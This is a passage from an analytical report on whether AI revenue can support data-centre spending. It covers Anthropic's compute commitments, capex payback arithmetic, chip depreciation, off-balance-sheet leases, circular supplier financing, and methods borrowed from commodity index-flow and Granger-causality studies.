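### What the backlogs show

Cloud companies also have large backlogs, which are contracts for services they have not yet delivered or recognised as revenue. A backlog can be strong evidence of demand because customers have already signed for the capacity, but how strong depends on who those customers are.

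The cloud companies' accounts make this hard to see. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, note that Google's deal with Anthropic appears in Google's filings only as part of a cloud backlog in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's filing is more informative. It shows a hosting commitment to Google of at least $121.3 billion, according to Sacra. If Google's backlog were $500 billion, for example, this one customer would account for about a quarter of it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft together, and owes much of its cloud spending however little its customers use. (Some of these suppliers are also investors in Anthropic.)

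At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services, less than the company's revenue for a single quarter. Anthropic's own commitments, including leases that had not yet begun, came to $895.4 billion, or 65 times as much. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

About $70 billion of this falls due within a year, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Another $378 billion, approximately, falls due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. If computing continues to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic will need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support those payments, roughly three times the present pace. The backlog that Anthropic's suppliers report is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects its users to pay, but users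 have committed to very little of that amount.

Some commitments are also less firm than they look. Cape Fear Advisors describe an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. The payments remaining from December 2026 would total $37.5 billion, but only about $3.75 billion of that, three months' payments, is certain at any time.

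### What one year's spending has to earn

End-user revenue means little until we know how much the data centres need. Take $1 trillion of capex, roughly one year's worth, and split it as Alphabet does, with 65% for servers and networking and 35% for buildings. Suppose the servers last five years, the buildings last twenty, and investors require a return of 10% a year. The level annual payment that returns the money with interest, as on a mortgage, is

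Payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where C is the cost, r is the required return and n is the life in years. The servers need $171.5 billion a year and the buildings $41.1 billion, or $212.6 billion in total.

Users have to pay more than this, because their payments must also cover power, staff, research and marketing. If half of each dollar from users is left for the data centres, users need to spend about $425 billion a year. The next table shows the spending needed, in billions of dollars a year, for different values of that share (a kind of profit margin) and different server lifetimes.

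| Server life | 70% left for data centres | 50% left | 30% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 430 | 605 | 1,010 |
| 4 years | 350 | 490 | 820 |
| 5 years | 305 | 425 | 710 |
| 6 years | 270 | 380 | 635 |

Assuming that half of revenue pays for equipment is probably not too pessimistic. Anthropic spends 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, and that has to cover its suppliers' power and staff as well as their equipment.

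Every entry in the table is above the $175 billion that users were paying in June, and the middle case, $425 billion, is about 2.4 times that amount. Carelessly adding up the revenue of two developers and two cloud companies happens to give the same $425 billion, so an analyst who made that mistake would conclude that users already cover the cost.

But not all of the trillion dollars is for AI. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capex at about $765 billion in 2026. Using that figure, the middle case requires about $325 billion a year.

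The larger difficulty is that companies intend to keep spending. If capex rises to $1.5 trillion in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts for nine companies, that year's data centres will need another $640 billion a year in revenue, bringing the total for the two years' data centres to about $1.06 trillion a year. CFA UK's summary says that industry revenue has grown by around 35% a quarter for over a year. At that rate from June 2026, it would reach $1.06 trillion a year at the end of 2027, just as the 2027 equipment was going into service. But growth at the leading developers seems to have slowed. You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. Adding Sacra's estimate for Anthropic at the end of October to OpenAI's $50 billion gives $130 billion, a rise of 24% in about three months. At that slower rate, the industry would earn about $640 billion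 a year by the end of 2027, about 40% less than it would need.

In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), the economists Bernstein and Cummings, who think AI is a bubble, find that their own estimate agrees well with several others, and that companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year of additional AI revenue by 2030. They say this is five to six times what the companies make now. That would put current AI revenue between $400 billion and $600 billion, so they must be using a much broader count than Exponential View's $175 billion. Forecasters therefore disagree about how much revenue AI already has, even though they agree on how much it needs. Measured against Exponential View's figure, the required increase is 14 to 17 times current revenue.

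A common shortcut makes the shortfall look even bigger. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia takes Nvidia's revenue for a year, doubles it to get the full cost of the data centres, and doubles it again to leave a margin for the companies that sell AI to users. According to Longterm Wiki, this once gave a gap of more than $500 billion between the revenue AI companies needed and what they earned. The rule compares a year's purchases with a single year's revenue, although the equipment will earn money for several years. This would be about right if companies bought the same amount every year, because each year's revenue would have to cover a share of several years' purchases, and those shares would add up to one year's worth. While purchases are doubling, the rule counts some revenue as needed this year that companies won't need until later.

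The same caution applies to two other comparisons. Dubach finds that chip makers' annual revenue from data centres in 2025 was about four times enterprise AI revenue. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, compares $30 billion of payments from users in the first quarter of 2026 with a $100 billion build-out. Both gaps are large, but neither means that users are paying only a quarter or a third of what they would need to pay.

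### How long chips last

Alphabet assumes that servers last six years, while Wachter and Wachter assumed that a quarter of AI capital wears out every year. Spreading the cost of $650 billion of servers evenly over six years gives annual depreciation of $108 billion, compared with $163 billion over four years. A company that chooses six years will report higher profits in the early years than one that chooses four, though both have spent the same cash. If those profits raise its share price, an optimistic accounting assumption can become part of the feedback loop.

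New chips do much more work for the same electricity, so an old chip may stop being worth running long before it breaks. But companies can move old chips from training the newest models to easier jobs, such as answering simple questions with small models, which may keep them useful for longer.

Which argument is right depends partly on demand. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to power and house. Even old chips can do that when computing is scarce. If demand disappoints, customers can get the newest chips cheaply, and the old ones become worthless sooner. Weak demand would therefore reduce the industry's revenue and, by shortening the life of its equipment, raise the revenue it needs. An analyst who tests a pessimistic sales forecast but still assumes servers last six years will understate the losses.

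### How solid today's demand is

Rapid growth is the main reason to think demand is real. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to You and Bye. They say few technology companies with over $1 billion of revenue ever grow by more than 100% a year. Sceptics can answer that growth from one successful product may not last. Much of the acceleration in 2026 may have come from coding agents, according to You and Bye, because these became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. If so, growth could slow once most programmers have them, unless AI becomes equally useful in other kinds of work.

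OpenAI's recent results give the sceptics some support. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own target. But sources blamed this partly on the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2, and Anthropic was still growing, so OpenAI's results may partly reflect customers switching developers rather than weaker demand for AI.

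Capacity shortages are harder to interpret. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, finds all three large cloud companies short of capacity in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term computing at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, which it would hardly do if it had idle machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* likewise estimates that data centres pay for themselves quickly at current prices and rates of use. However, developers use more computing for research than for serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. (The second figure is more than the $8.9 billion that Sacra's numbers imply for all of Anthropic's computing in those months, so the two sources probably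 define the category differently.) A shortage that comes mostly from research is weaker evidence of what users will pay than of how much developers want to build better models.

Those who think demand is thin point to losses such as OpenAI's operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, reported by Landymore. According to 虎嗅网, more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only about 100 million pay, and advertising brings in just $3 billion a year. If investors are paying for the service, its popularity is weak evidence of what people would spend at full price.

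Anthropic's accounts partly show how much of the spending end users pay for. Customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of the year for services that cost $2.4 billion to run. Even after subtracting the cloud companies' cut, which Anthropic counts as a marketing cost, this suggests it is not selling below the direct cost of supply. Its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

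Whether this settles the question depends on how we treat research. If developers could stop improving their models and keep their customers, research would be an optional investment and today's prices would be profitable. OpenAI's growth stalled after one disappointing release, GPT-6.2, which suggests they can't. Research then looks more like a running cost that users have to cover before the industry can support itself.

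Falling prices need not reduce total spending, because usage can grow enough to make up for them. According to CFA UK's summary, each 10% cut in the price of using a model raises usage by 12% to 18%, which would raise total spending by 1% to 6%. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, but greater use more than offset this, and total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Lower prices still hurt suppliers, because the extra use requires more computing and their costs may rise faster than their revenue.

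Another worry is that companies are paying from trial budgets, which they will cut once somebody asks for results. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that businesses already struggle to show AI's total cost, and that those costs are changing faster than their ability to explain AI's value. But 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges for actual use, so most of it did not come from unused subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning its customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much.

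Few trials grow ninefold, but the comparison starts before coding agents became widely useful, and most of these customers have not yet gone through a second year of budgets at the new level. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum payment, so the amount they commit to gives some indication of how long they expect their use to last. Between June and September, the amount under contract grew by 28%, while quarterly revenue grew by 47%.

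## Tracing the financing of data centres and chips

Users do not yet pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres, so companies must be getting some of the money elsewhere. In a flow study, researchers trace that money and try to work out whether the spending would have happened without it. The tracing is mostly bookkeeping, but establishing cause is much harder, and the commodity economists made some instructive mistakes when they tried.

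### How flow studies worked in commodities

A flow study starts with data on who bought what. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, has published index investors' weekly positions in 12 farm commodities, with data from January 2006 onwards. Tang and Xiong (2012), in *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities*, calculated flows by multiplying each week's change in the number of contracts by the previous week's price. If index investors increased their holdings from 100,000 wheat contracts to 110,000, and a contract was worth $40,000 the week before, the inflow was $400 million. This method avoids the flaw in Masters's totals, which rose with prices even when nobody bought anything.

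By early 2008 nearly $20 billion had flowed into the 12 commodities. Investors then withdrew so much that by March 2009 the running total had fallen to minus $5 billion. Prices rose and fell with the flows, but Tang and Xiong point out that the flows could have been either causing the price changes or responding to them.

To find out, they compared commodities that index funds bought with similar ones the funds did not buy. Chicago and Kansas wheat were each in at least one of the two main indices, while Minneapolis wheat was in neither. A bad harvest should affect all three, but index funds put new money into only the first two.

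Tang and Xiong used daily returns from 1998 to 2011 for 24 commodities and measured how closely each one moved with oil, which has a large weight in both indices. They allowed for movements in shares, bonds, the dollar and emerging markets. After 2004, the correlation with oil rose by 0.04 a year for commodities outside the indices and by 0.06 a year for those inside. Over seven years, those increases total 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Correlations among commodities traded in China did not rise in the same way, which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, Chinese demand.

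Only the gap of 0.14 is evidence about index investment. It may understate the effect, because farmers and consumers switch between similar crops and so pass some of the effect on to commodities outside the indices. Or it could overstate the effect, because the indices favour big, heavily traded commodities, which might have become more sensitive to the world economy even without index investment. The result is also only about prices moving together, so it doesn't show whether $125 a barrel was too high a price for oil.

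Singleton (2014) studied the oil price and, like Masters, had to infer index investors' oil positions from their positions in farm commodities. When the inferred positions had grown over the previous 13 weeks, oil futures tended to earn higher returns afterwards. Hamilton and Wu (2015), in *Effects of Index-Fund Investing on Commodity Futures Prices*, found some support for this between 2006 and 2009, but the relation did not hold outside those years or when they used a more general method to infer the positions. In farm commodities, where they had the regulator's own counts, index positions didn't help predict returns.

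### Flows that carry no news

Even a perfect count of positions would not establish whether investors' buying raised the price. If a fund expects an oil shortage and buys oil futures, and the price then rises, the expected shortage could explain both the purchase and the price rise. The best evidence would come from investors who buy for reasons unrelated to supply or demand.

Henderson, Pearson and Wang (2015), in *New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets*, thought they had found such purchases. Banks sell commodity-linked notes, bonds whose payout depends on the price of a commodity such as copper. A bank that has sold $10 million of copper notes loses money if copper rises, so it protects itself by buying copper futures. It has to do this whatever it thinks of copper, and the amount it buys depends on how many notes it sold. If prices rise when banks hedge, the purchases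 themselves are probably moving them. On about 350 days when banks set the terms of such notes, commodity prices rose by 0.29% on average.

Ready and Ready (2021), in *Order Flows and Financial Investor Impacts in Commodity Futures Markets*, checked whether the trades were big enough to do this by estimating how far an ordinary purchase moves the price. In gold, buying $1 million of futures raises the price by about 0.002%. The average hedge was only about $11 million, which should have raised prices by less than 0.06%. The hedges could explain even less of the price rise in the most liquid markets, which accounted for about 90% of the notes. Prices there rose by 0.24%, of which the hedges could explain only 0.026 percentage points.

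For about half of the notes, the bank had announced an expected pricing date in advance, and prices did not rise on average on those days. They rose only when the bank had been free to choose the day. The most likely explanation is that banks preferred to issue notes on days when prices were already rising. Henderson and colleagues had anticipated this possibility, so they also tested the notes' final valuation days, which banks fix long in advance. They found that prices fell on those days, as banks sold their futures, but Ready and Ready could not reproduce that result.

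The same paper did find that the much larger trades of index investors moved prices. The effect was small, came mostly in the minutes before the market set its daily closing price, and largely disappeared within a week.

Index investors were usually trading existing contracts with people willing to take the other side, so a small effect on prices is not surprising. Financing has a more direct effect in computing, because a neocloud that can't borrow $5 billion for chips may not buy them. We can therefore learn little from the commodity results about how large the effect of finance on data centres should be, but we can take two checks from them. The companies receiving the money should not have chosen when it arrived, and the spending that follows should be in proportion to it.

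### Sources and uses of funds

For any company, the money coming in has to equal the money going out:

operating cash + borrowing + share sales + supplier money = capex + payments to shareholders + other investments + additions to savings

Operating cash is what remains of customers' payments after running costs. Supplier money is investment or credit from the companies that sell the equipment.

It is often impossible to say which source of money paid for a company's data centres, so it is more useful to compare its capex with its operating cash. Suppose a company has $100 billion of operating cash, spends $90 billion on capex and $40 billion on buying back its own shares, and borrows $30 billion. Its loan documents may say that the $30 billion is for data centres, but if it couldn't borrow, it could still build everything it had planned by cutting its share purchases to $10 billion. If its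 capex were $120 billion, it would be $20 billion short without borrowing, even if it paid nothing to shareholders.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about 40% of their operating cash on capital expenditure (capex) in 2023 and about two thirds in 2025, according to their annual reports. In August 2026, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecast negative free operating cash flow (operating cash minus capex) in both 2026 and 2027 for those five companies and SpaceX, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). S&P expects the six companies' capex to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. It thinks revenue growth may speed up and capex growth may slow in 2028, with free cash flow recovering by 2029.

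Nobody publishes a full account of this kind for the whole industry, so the directions in the next table are more certain than the sizes.

| Source | Evidence of its size | Direction since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | Capex took about 40% of it at five companies in 2023 and about two thirds in 2025 | Growing, but covering a smaller share of spending |
| Bonds | AI companies borrowed record amounts in 2025 | Up |
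| Private credit (loans from investment funds) | An investment firm took 80% of the venture that owns Meta's $27 billion Hyperion project | Up |
| Leases | Five hyperscalers had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025 | Up |
| Share sales | Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $146 billion in two sales since May 2026 | Up |
| Supplier money | Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in their customers | Probably up, but no reliable total |

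The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. When a fund lends to a building's owner and Meta rents the building, it appears under both private credit and leases.

The companies also differ a lot. Anthropic's two share sales since May brought in 22 times as much cash as its operations produced in the first nine months of 2026. It raised much of that money for later years, so the ratio is better evidence of its plans than of who is paying for its computing today.

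In 2023 the big five's operating cash covered their building plans more than twice over, so a fall in share prices would have taken no cash from those plans. If S&P is right, a loss of confidence among lenders could now force some of these companies to cut their plans, which makes a high loop gain possible. Dependence on lenders doesn't show that the gain is high, because lenders may be responding to good forecasts of what users will pay.

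### Promises that do not count as debt

Much of the new finance never appears as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. Under American rules, a company records a lease only when it starts using the asset. If it signs a 15-year lease in 2026 on a building that opens in 2028, the lease stays off its balance sheet until then. Meanwhile, the building's owner can borrow against the promised rent to pay for construction.

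Meta set up a joint venture for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the venture, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The project's bonds carried an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%.

The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future data centre lease payments at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Leases that had not yet begun made up $662 billion of that, or 68%.

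Two central banks published wider counts in November 2026. The US Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of commitments at seven big technology companies, none of which was recorded as debt. Besides leases that have not begun, it counted take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less, and residual value guarantees. Under such a guarantee, a tenant might promise that a data centre will still be worth $6 billion after four years. If the owner can then sell it for only $2 billion, the tenant pays the other $4 billion. The tenant would owe this money when demand for computing was weak, which is also when it could least afford to pay.

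The following day the European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic had a combined total of more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments as of the second quarter. That was well above the liabilities these companies report, according to Lichtenberg.

Neither total measures how much computing the companies will build. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from Google, and Google promises to buy chips from Broadcom to supply it, the ECB's sample includes both promises, although the same users would ultimately pay for both. The overlap could be large, since Alphabet's purchase commitments and Anthropic's total commitments together came to about $1.8 trillion at the end of September, or 45% of the ECB's figure for the previous quarter. It still makes sense for a central bank to count each promise, because a company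 can break any of them.

The ECB compared the shift to debt with both the dotcom and subprime bubbles. Its staff see several features of the 2008 crisis in AI finance, including debt-like obligations kept off balance sheets, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and borrowing that builds up outside the banks. They also think bond investors may not believe the credit ratings. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would take $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books to prevent fire sales and ratings downgrades. In the ECB's bad scenario for AI, earnings disappoint, the hidden debt appears on balance sheets more gradually, as leases begin, and the companies' credit ratings fall.

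In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB does not expect banks to lose much directly from a fall in AI asset prices, but it is more concerned about banks' links to investment funds and other lenders. Shaping Tomorrow likewise expects much of the damage from disappointing AI revenue to fall on insurers, pension funds and private credit.

These warnings mostly describe what would happen if demand fell short, and they offer little evidence that it will. A company with enormous lease commitments and plenty of customers is in no trouble, and managers who foresee a lot of demand would make commitments this large. The review's more relevant complaint is that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

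### What is left when supplier and customer are combined

Analysts can adjust for circular financing by consolidating a supplier and its customer, which means treating them as one company and cancelling any sales between them. Accountants do this as standard when one company controls another, but a supplier that owns only a small stake in its customer doesn't have to.

An imaginary cloud company sells computing to an AI developer, which also spends $5 billion a year on staff. All figures are in billions of dollars.

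| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company invests in developer | 0 | 30 |
| Users pay developer | 20 | 20 |
| Developer pays cloud company | 15 | 45 |
| Other customers pay cloud company | 25 | 25 |
| Cloud company's reported revenue | 40 | 70 |
| Revenue of the two combined | 45 | 45 |

The cloud company reports revenue growth of 75%. The two businesses' combined revenue from outside hasn't changed, because users and other customers paid what they paid last year. The cloud company's profit may also rise, because it records the $30 billion stake as an asset, which doesn't reduce profit, and the money that comes back as revenue. If the extra computing costs $20 billion to supply, the company reports another $10 billion of profit, although the two businesses together have spent $20 billion and received nothing more from outside.

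If pension funds had invested the $30 billion instead, the combined revenue would still be $45 billion, because an investment is not a sale. The test therefore excludes investor-funded sales whoever the investor is. The supplier's involvement mainly affects who loses money if the developer fails. Analysts who look only for circular deals will miss the same problem when the money comes from someone other than the supplier.

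Alphabet, for example, owns part of Anthropic, which has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting. Alphabet can earn cloud revenue when Anthropic buys computing and also record a profit when investors value Anthropic more highly. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the ECB, the "other income" of both Alphabet and Amazon includes gains from revaluing their Anthropic stakes.

But users' payments already cover Anthropic's current computing. In the third quarter they would have done so even without its five largest customers, who might have been spending investors' money. Consolidating Google's and Anthropic's accounts would cancel Google's sales to Anthropic, but the users' payments that replaced them would be larger. The deal is circular in form, but it does not currently seem to be creating demand that users aren't paying for. The long-term commitments are much less secure,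 because they depend on revenue that Anthropic does not yet have.

OpenAI would probably do worse on this test, because it is spending far more than it takes in. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave. To test Nvidia's revenue, an analyst would have to combine its accounts with those of the neoclouds and cloud companies that buy its chips and the developers that rent them, then measure how much money came in from outside the group. ECB staff argue that such deals inflate the expected revenue of both chip makers and cloud providers, because a firm's financing decisions partly create the demand it reports.

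### Reasons to expect outside money anyway

Borrowing is a normal way to pay for something that will earn money for years. A power company borrows to build a power station instead of saving the full price first, since the people who will use it next decade can't pay for it now. By this argument, the 2023 boom was unusual because it was funded with cash, which only very profitable companies could have managed. Lending by suppliers isn't new either, as telecom equipment makers lent to their customers in the late 1990s.

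The argument works better for buildings than for chips. Most of the spending goes on equipment that may last only five years or so. If a company borrows $100 billion for chips at 7% interest and repays it in equal instalments over 15 years, it still owes $77 billion after five years, when the chips may be worth almost nothing. A five-year loan would avoid this, but the payments would be about $24 billion a year instead of $11 billion. We can therefore learn more from the length of the loans than from their amount. A lender who insists on repayment before the chips wear out is relying on demand in the next few years. If the loan runs longer, the lender is relying on the borrower to find another use for the building or another source of money.

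Defenders of supplier finance can also say that suppliers know the market best. Nvidia sees the orders of nearly every large buyer, and a cloud company can see how heavily its customers use the machines they rent. If suppliers are willing to risk their own money on a customer, perhaps outsiders should take that as a good sign.

How good a supplier's investment is as evidence of demand depends on what the supplier gives up. Say a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, so its stake has really cost it $3 billion. It gains even if the stake is worth only $4 billion, though it apparently valued the stake at $10 billion. But if chips are so scarce that another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the chip maker has given up the full amount, and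 its investment is a serious bet on the neocloud. Supplier money is therefore better evidence of demand during a shortage than after one. By this reasoning, a rise in supplier investment when chips have become easy to buy would be a bad sign.

### Which events could test the link

To repeat the study of commodity notes for AI, an analyst needs to find a change in funding that is unrelated to demand for AI. The analyst can then compare companies that depend on that funding with companies that don't, much as Tang and Xiong compared wheat that was in the commodity indices with wheat that wasn't.

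Interest rates are one possible source of funding shocks that don't come from AI. The ECB reports that energy supply disruptions have pushed up inflation in 2026, and that major central banks have tightened policy in response. Long-term borrowing costs have also risen, partly because of worries about government finances. Companies have already planned for the rate rises they expect, so only the unexpected part of a rise is useful here. According to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026), some Federal Reserve policymakers have suggested a half-point rise in December. If the Fed did this when investors expected a quarter-point rise, the extra quarter point would be a shock to AI funding that had little to do with news about AI.

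That quarter-point would add $25 million a year to the cost of a $10 billion loan, too little to deter a neocloud with a firm forecast of demand. If neoclouds cancelled billions of dollars of orders while cash-rich hyperscalers carried on, the cancelled orders had probably depended on lenders' willingness to lend. Higher energy prices complicate this comparison because they make data centres more expensive to run, but they do so for both groups.

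Even a sharp cut in chip orders wouldn't prove that demand was missing. Lenders sometimes refuse good borrowers, so a neocloud might cancel its order although customers were waiting for the chips. If another buyer, such as Amazon, then took the chips at the same price, that would suggest the demand was real and only the neocloud's financing had failed. If nobody wanted them, the loan was probably the reason for the order.

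Loan repayment dates may provide a cleaner test. A company that took out a four-year loan in 2023 has to find new money in 2027, and it chose that date long before anyone could know what credit conditions would be. Researchers could compare companies whose loans fall due in a month when credit is tight with similar companies whose loans fall due later. This would avoid the mistake in the study of commodity notes and give many more observations than the industry's fifteen or so quarterly totals.

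Large share sales have the same flaw as the notes with flexible dates. Companies prefer to list when investors are enthusiastic, so Anthropic's listing can't serve as a news-free shock. The ECB warned in November that a wave of big listings could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The index-fund purchases that follow a listing are a better candidate. Once a large company joins a share index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares on a date set by the index's rules, and they sell a little of everything else to pay for them. This pushes down other companies' share prices for reasons unrelated to their business. However, the newly listed company gets no cash when funds buy its shares from other investors, so the effect on data centres would come only later, through cheaper share sales or loans.

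Changes in the rules for lenders could also work. If a regulator made insurers hold more capital against all private loans, data centre developers would find it harder to borrow, even with no change in demand for AI. But if the regulator acted because it had begun to doubt AI companies' revenue, the rule would reflect the information that the analyst is trying to exclude.

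## Testing which comes first, demand or spending

The order in which demand and spending rose might show what prompted a company to build data centres, which its loans and share sales don't reveal. Commodity economists relied heavily on the Granger test to study that order. The test works badly on the AI boom because the boom is short and because a company that forecasts demand correctly also spends before its customers pay.

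### How the Granger test works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether growth in data centre spending, X, helps to forecast growth in users' payments, Y. The analyst begins by forecasting payments from their own past:

Yₜ = c + a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖYₜ₋ₖ + error

Economists call the k past quarters lags. The regression chooses the constant c and the coefficients a₁ to aₖ that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The analyst then runs another regression that also includes past spending:

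Yₜ = c + a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖYₜ₋ₖ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₖXₜ₋ₖ + error

Extra terms always reduce the errors a little, even if X is a list of random numbers. The analyst therefore has to check whether the errors shrink by more than luck would explain, using

F = [(R₁ − R₂) / k] / [R₂ / (n − 2k − 1)]

R₁ is the sum of squared errors without past spending, R₂ is the sum with it, and n is the number of usable observations. The degrees of freedom, n − 2k − 1, are the number of usable observations minus the total number of estimated coefficients.

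With 109 observations and four lags, there are 100 degrees of freedom. If adding past spending to the regression reduces the sum of squared errors from 100 to 80, F is (20/4)/(80/100) = 6.25. If past spending did not help predict payments, F would exceed 2.46 only one time in twenty. Because 6.25 is above 2.46, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that all four b coefficients are zero and says that spending "Granger-causes" payments. The analyst then swaps X and Y to test whether payments Granger-cause spending.

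The test covers all the b coefficients jointly because spending is usually similar from one quarter to the next. This may make it impossible to separate each quarter's contribution to the forecast, so each coefficient can look insignificant even when together they improve the forecast a lot.

The test needs enough lags to catch slow effects, but each added lag leaves less data to estimate from. Analysts who try several lag lengths and report the best result will also find relations that aren't there, unless they require stronger evidence to offset the extra attempts.

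Even a clear rejection of the null hypothesis in a Granger causality test shows only that X helps to predict Y, not that X causes Y. For example, the number of people carrying umbrellas in the morning helps to predict rain at lunchtime because they have seen the weather forecast. A third factor can also affect both series at different speeds. If a better AI model leads companies to order chips within a month and customers to pay more within six months, spending will predict payments without causing them. Grosche (2012), in *Limitations of Granger Causality Analysis to assess the price effects*, notes that the method also assumes that the direction of a causal relation stays the same, although its strength and delay may change.

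### What it found in commodities

Irwin and Sanders (2010) ran the test for the OECD in *The Impact of Index and Swap Funds on Commodity Futures Markets*. For 12 farm markets, they had 186 weeks of data on index traders' positions, from June 2006 to December 2009. For crude oil and natural gas, they had to use the positions of swap dealers, mostly banks, which trade for many kinds of client. On the dates the regulator had checked, only 41% of the dealers' long positions in oil came from index investment.

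Irwin and Sanders's example of Chicago wheat shows why the order matters. In weeks when index traders bought 3,000 more contracts, the wheat price was typically about 0.6% higher. But when they compared each week's purchases with the following week's price change, the relation disappeared.

In the full test, index positions helped to predict returns in only two of the 12 farm markets. Cotton prices tended to rise after index traders bought, and corn prices tended to fall. Chance doesn't easily explain either result, even with 12 markets tested, but the theory that index buying pushes prices up can't explain the corn result. Across all 12 markets, the combined effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger index positions also tended to come before calmer markets, though Irwin and Sanders warn that a third factor may explain this.

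Hans Stoll and Robert Whaley, finance professors at Vanderbilt University, reached a similar conclusion in a study published in 2010. When Vanderbilt University (2009) announced the study, it said that more intervention against index investors would be a mistake. Stoll and Whaley tested whether index positions helped to predict prices and whether prices helped to predict index positions. Of the markets they studied, prices helped to predict positions only in Kansas wheat, where investors may have been following the price.

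Grosche reviewed six studies of this kind, including these two. The studies found few significant relations between index trading and later prices, and nearly as many of those were negative as positive. Grosche's later review, *What Does Granger Causality Prove?* (2014), adds that researchers interpret such results in three different ways, so even a significant result would not have ended the dispute.

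### Why finding nothing proved so little

Weekly commodity prices move so much that a test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the price of wheat typically moves 5% in a week, and a week of heavy index buying raises the next week's price by 0.25%. With 186 weeks of data, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.37%, which is larger than the effect itself. The test would detect the effect only about one time in ten, even though 50 weeks of such buying would raise the price by about 13%.

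Irwin and Sanders acknowledged this weakness, and estimated all the farm markets together partly to reduce it. Frenk's *Review of Irwin and Sanders 2010 OECD Reports* (2010), written for the campaign group Better Markets, argues that commodity prices are too volatile for the test to mean anything and that readers can disregard the study. This goes too far, because noise makes a failure to find an effect less informative but is not evidence that the effect exists. Frenk also relies on charts in which money flows and prices rise together, which have the same problem as Masters's original evidence.

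The test can also miss effects that happen too quickly. Traders may raise the price within minutes of an index fund's order, so by the following week there is nothing left to predict. *The role of index trading in price formation* (Gilbert and Pfuderer, 2014) addressed this with instrumental variables, a method in which researchers find something that changes index positions but has no other connection with the price, and use only the part of the buying that it explains. The paper found stronger signs that index trading affected grain and oilseed prices in the same period, although its ordinary Granger tests mostly found nothing. *Bubbles, Food Prices, and Speculation* (Aulerich, Irwin and Garcia, 2013) used the regulator's unpublished daily records instead of weekly ones. According to Grosche, an earlier paper by the same three economists found significant relations most often at a lag of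 one day.

Other effects may be too slow for a short lag to detect. Frenk points out that Irwin and Sanders used a one-week lag in almost every market, although a speculative boom might build up over months. Singleton's 13-week measure of flows did predict oil returns. In *Effects of index-fund investing on commodity futures prices*, Hamilton and Wu tried every window from one to 26 weeks and found that 12 weeks, close to Singleton's choice, worked best. But on two later years of data, the relation's average squared error was 24.01, worse than the 21.97 from forecasting no change every week. A long window can find slow effects that a short one misses, but in a single boom and bust it can also pick up a coincidence. Anyone using long windows on AI data should choose them in advance and check the results against later quarters.

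### Fifteen quarters of AI data

The AI boom has even less data, with only 15 quarters from the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. A test with four lags, or one year of history, can't use the first four quarters as outcomes, so it has 11 usable observations. It estimates nine coefficients (one constant, four for past payments and four for past spending), which leaves two degrees of freedom.

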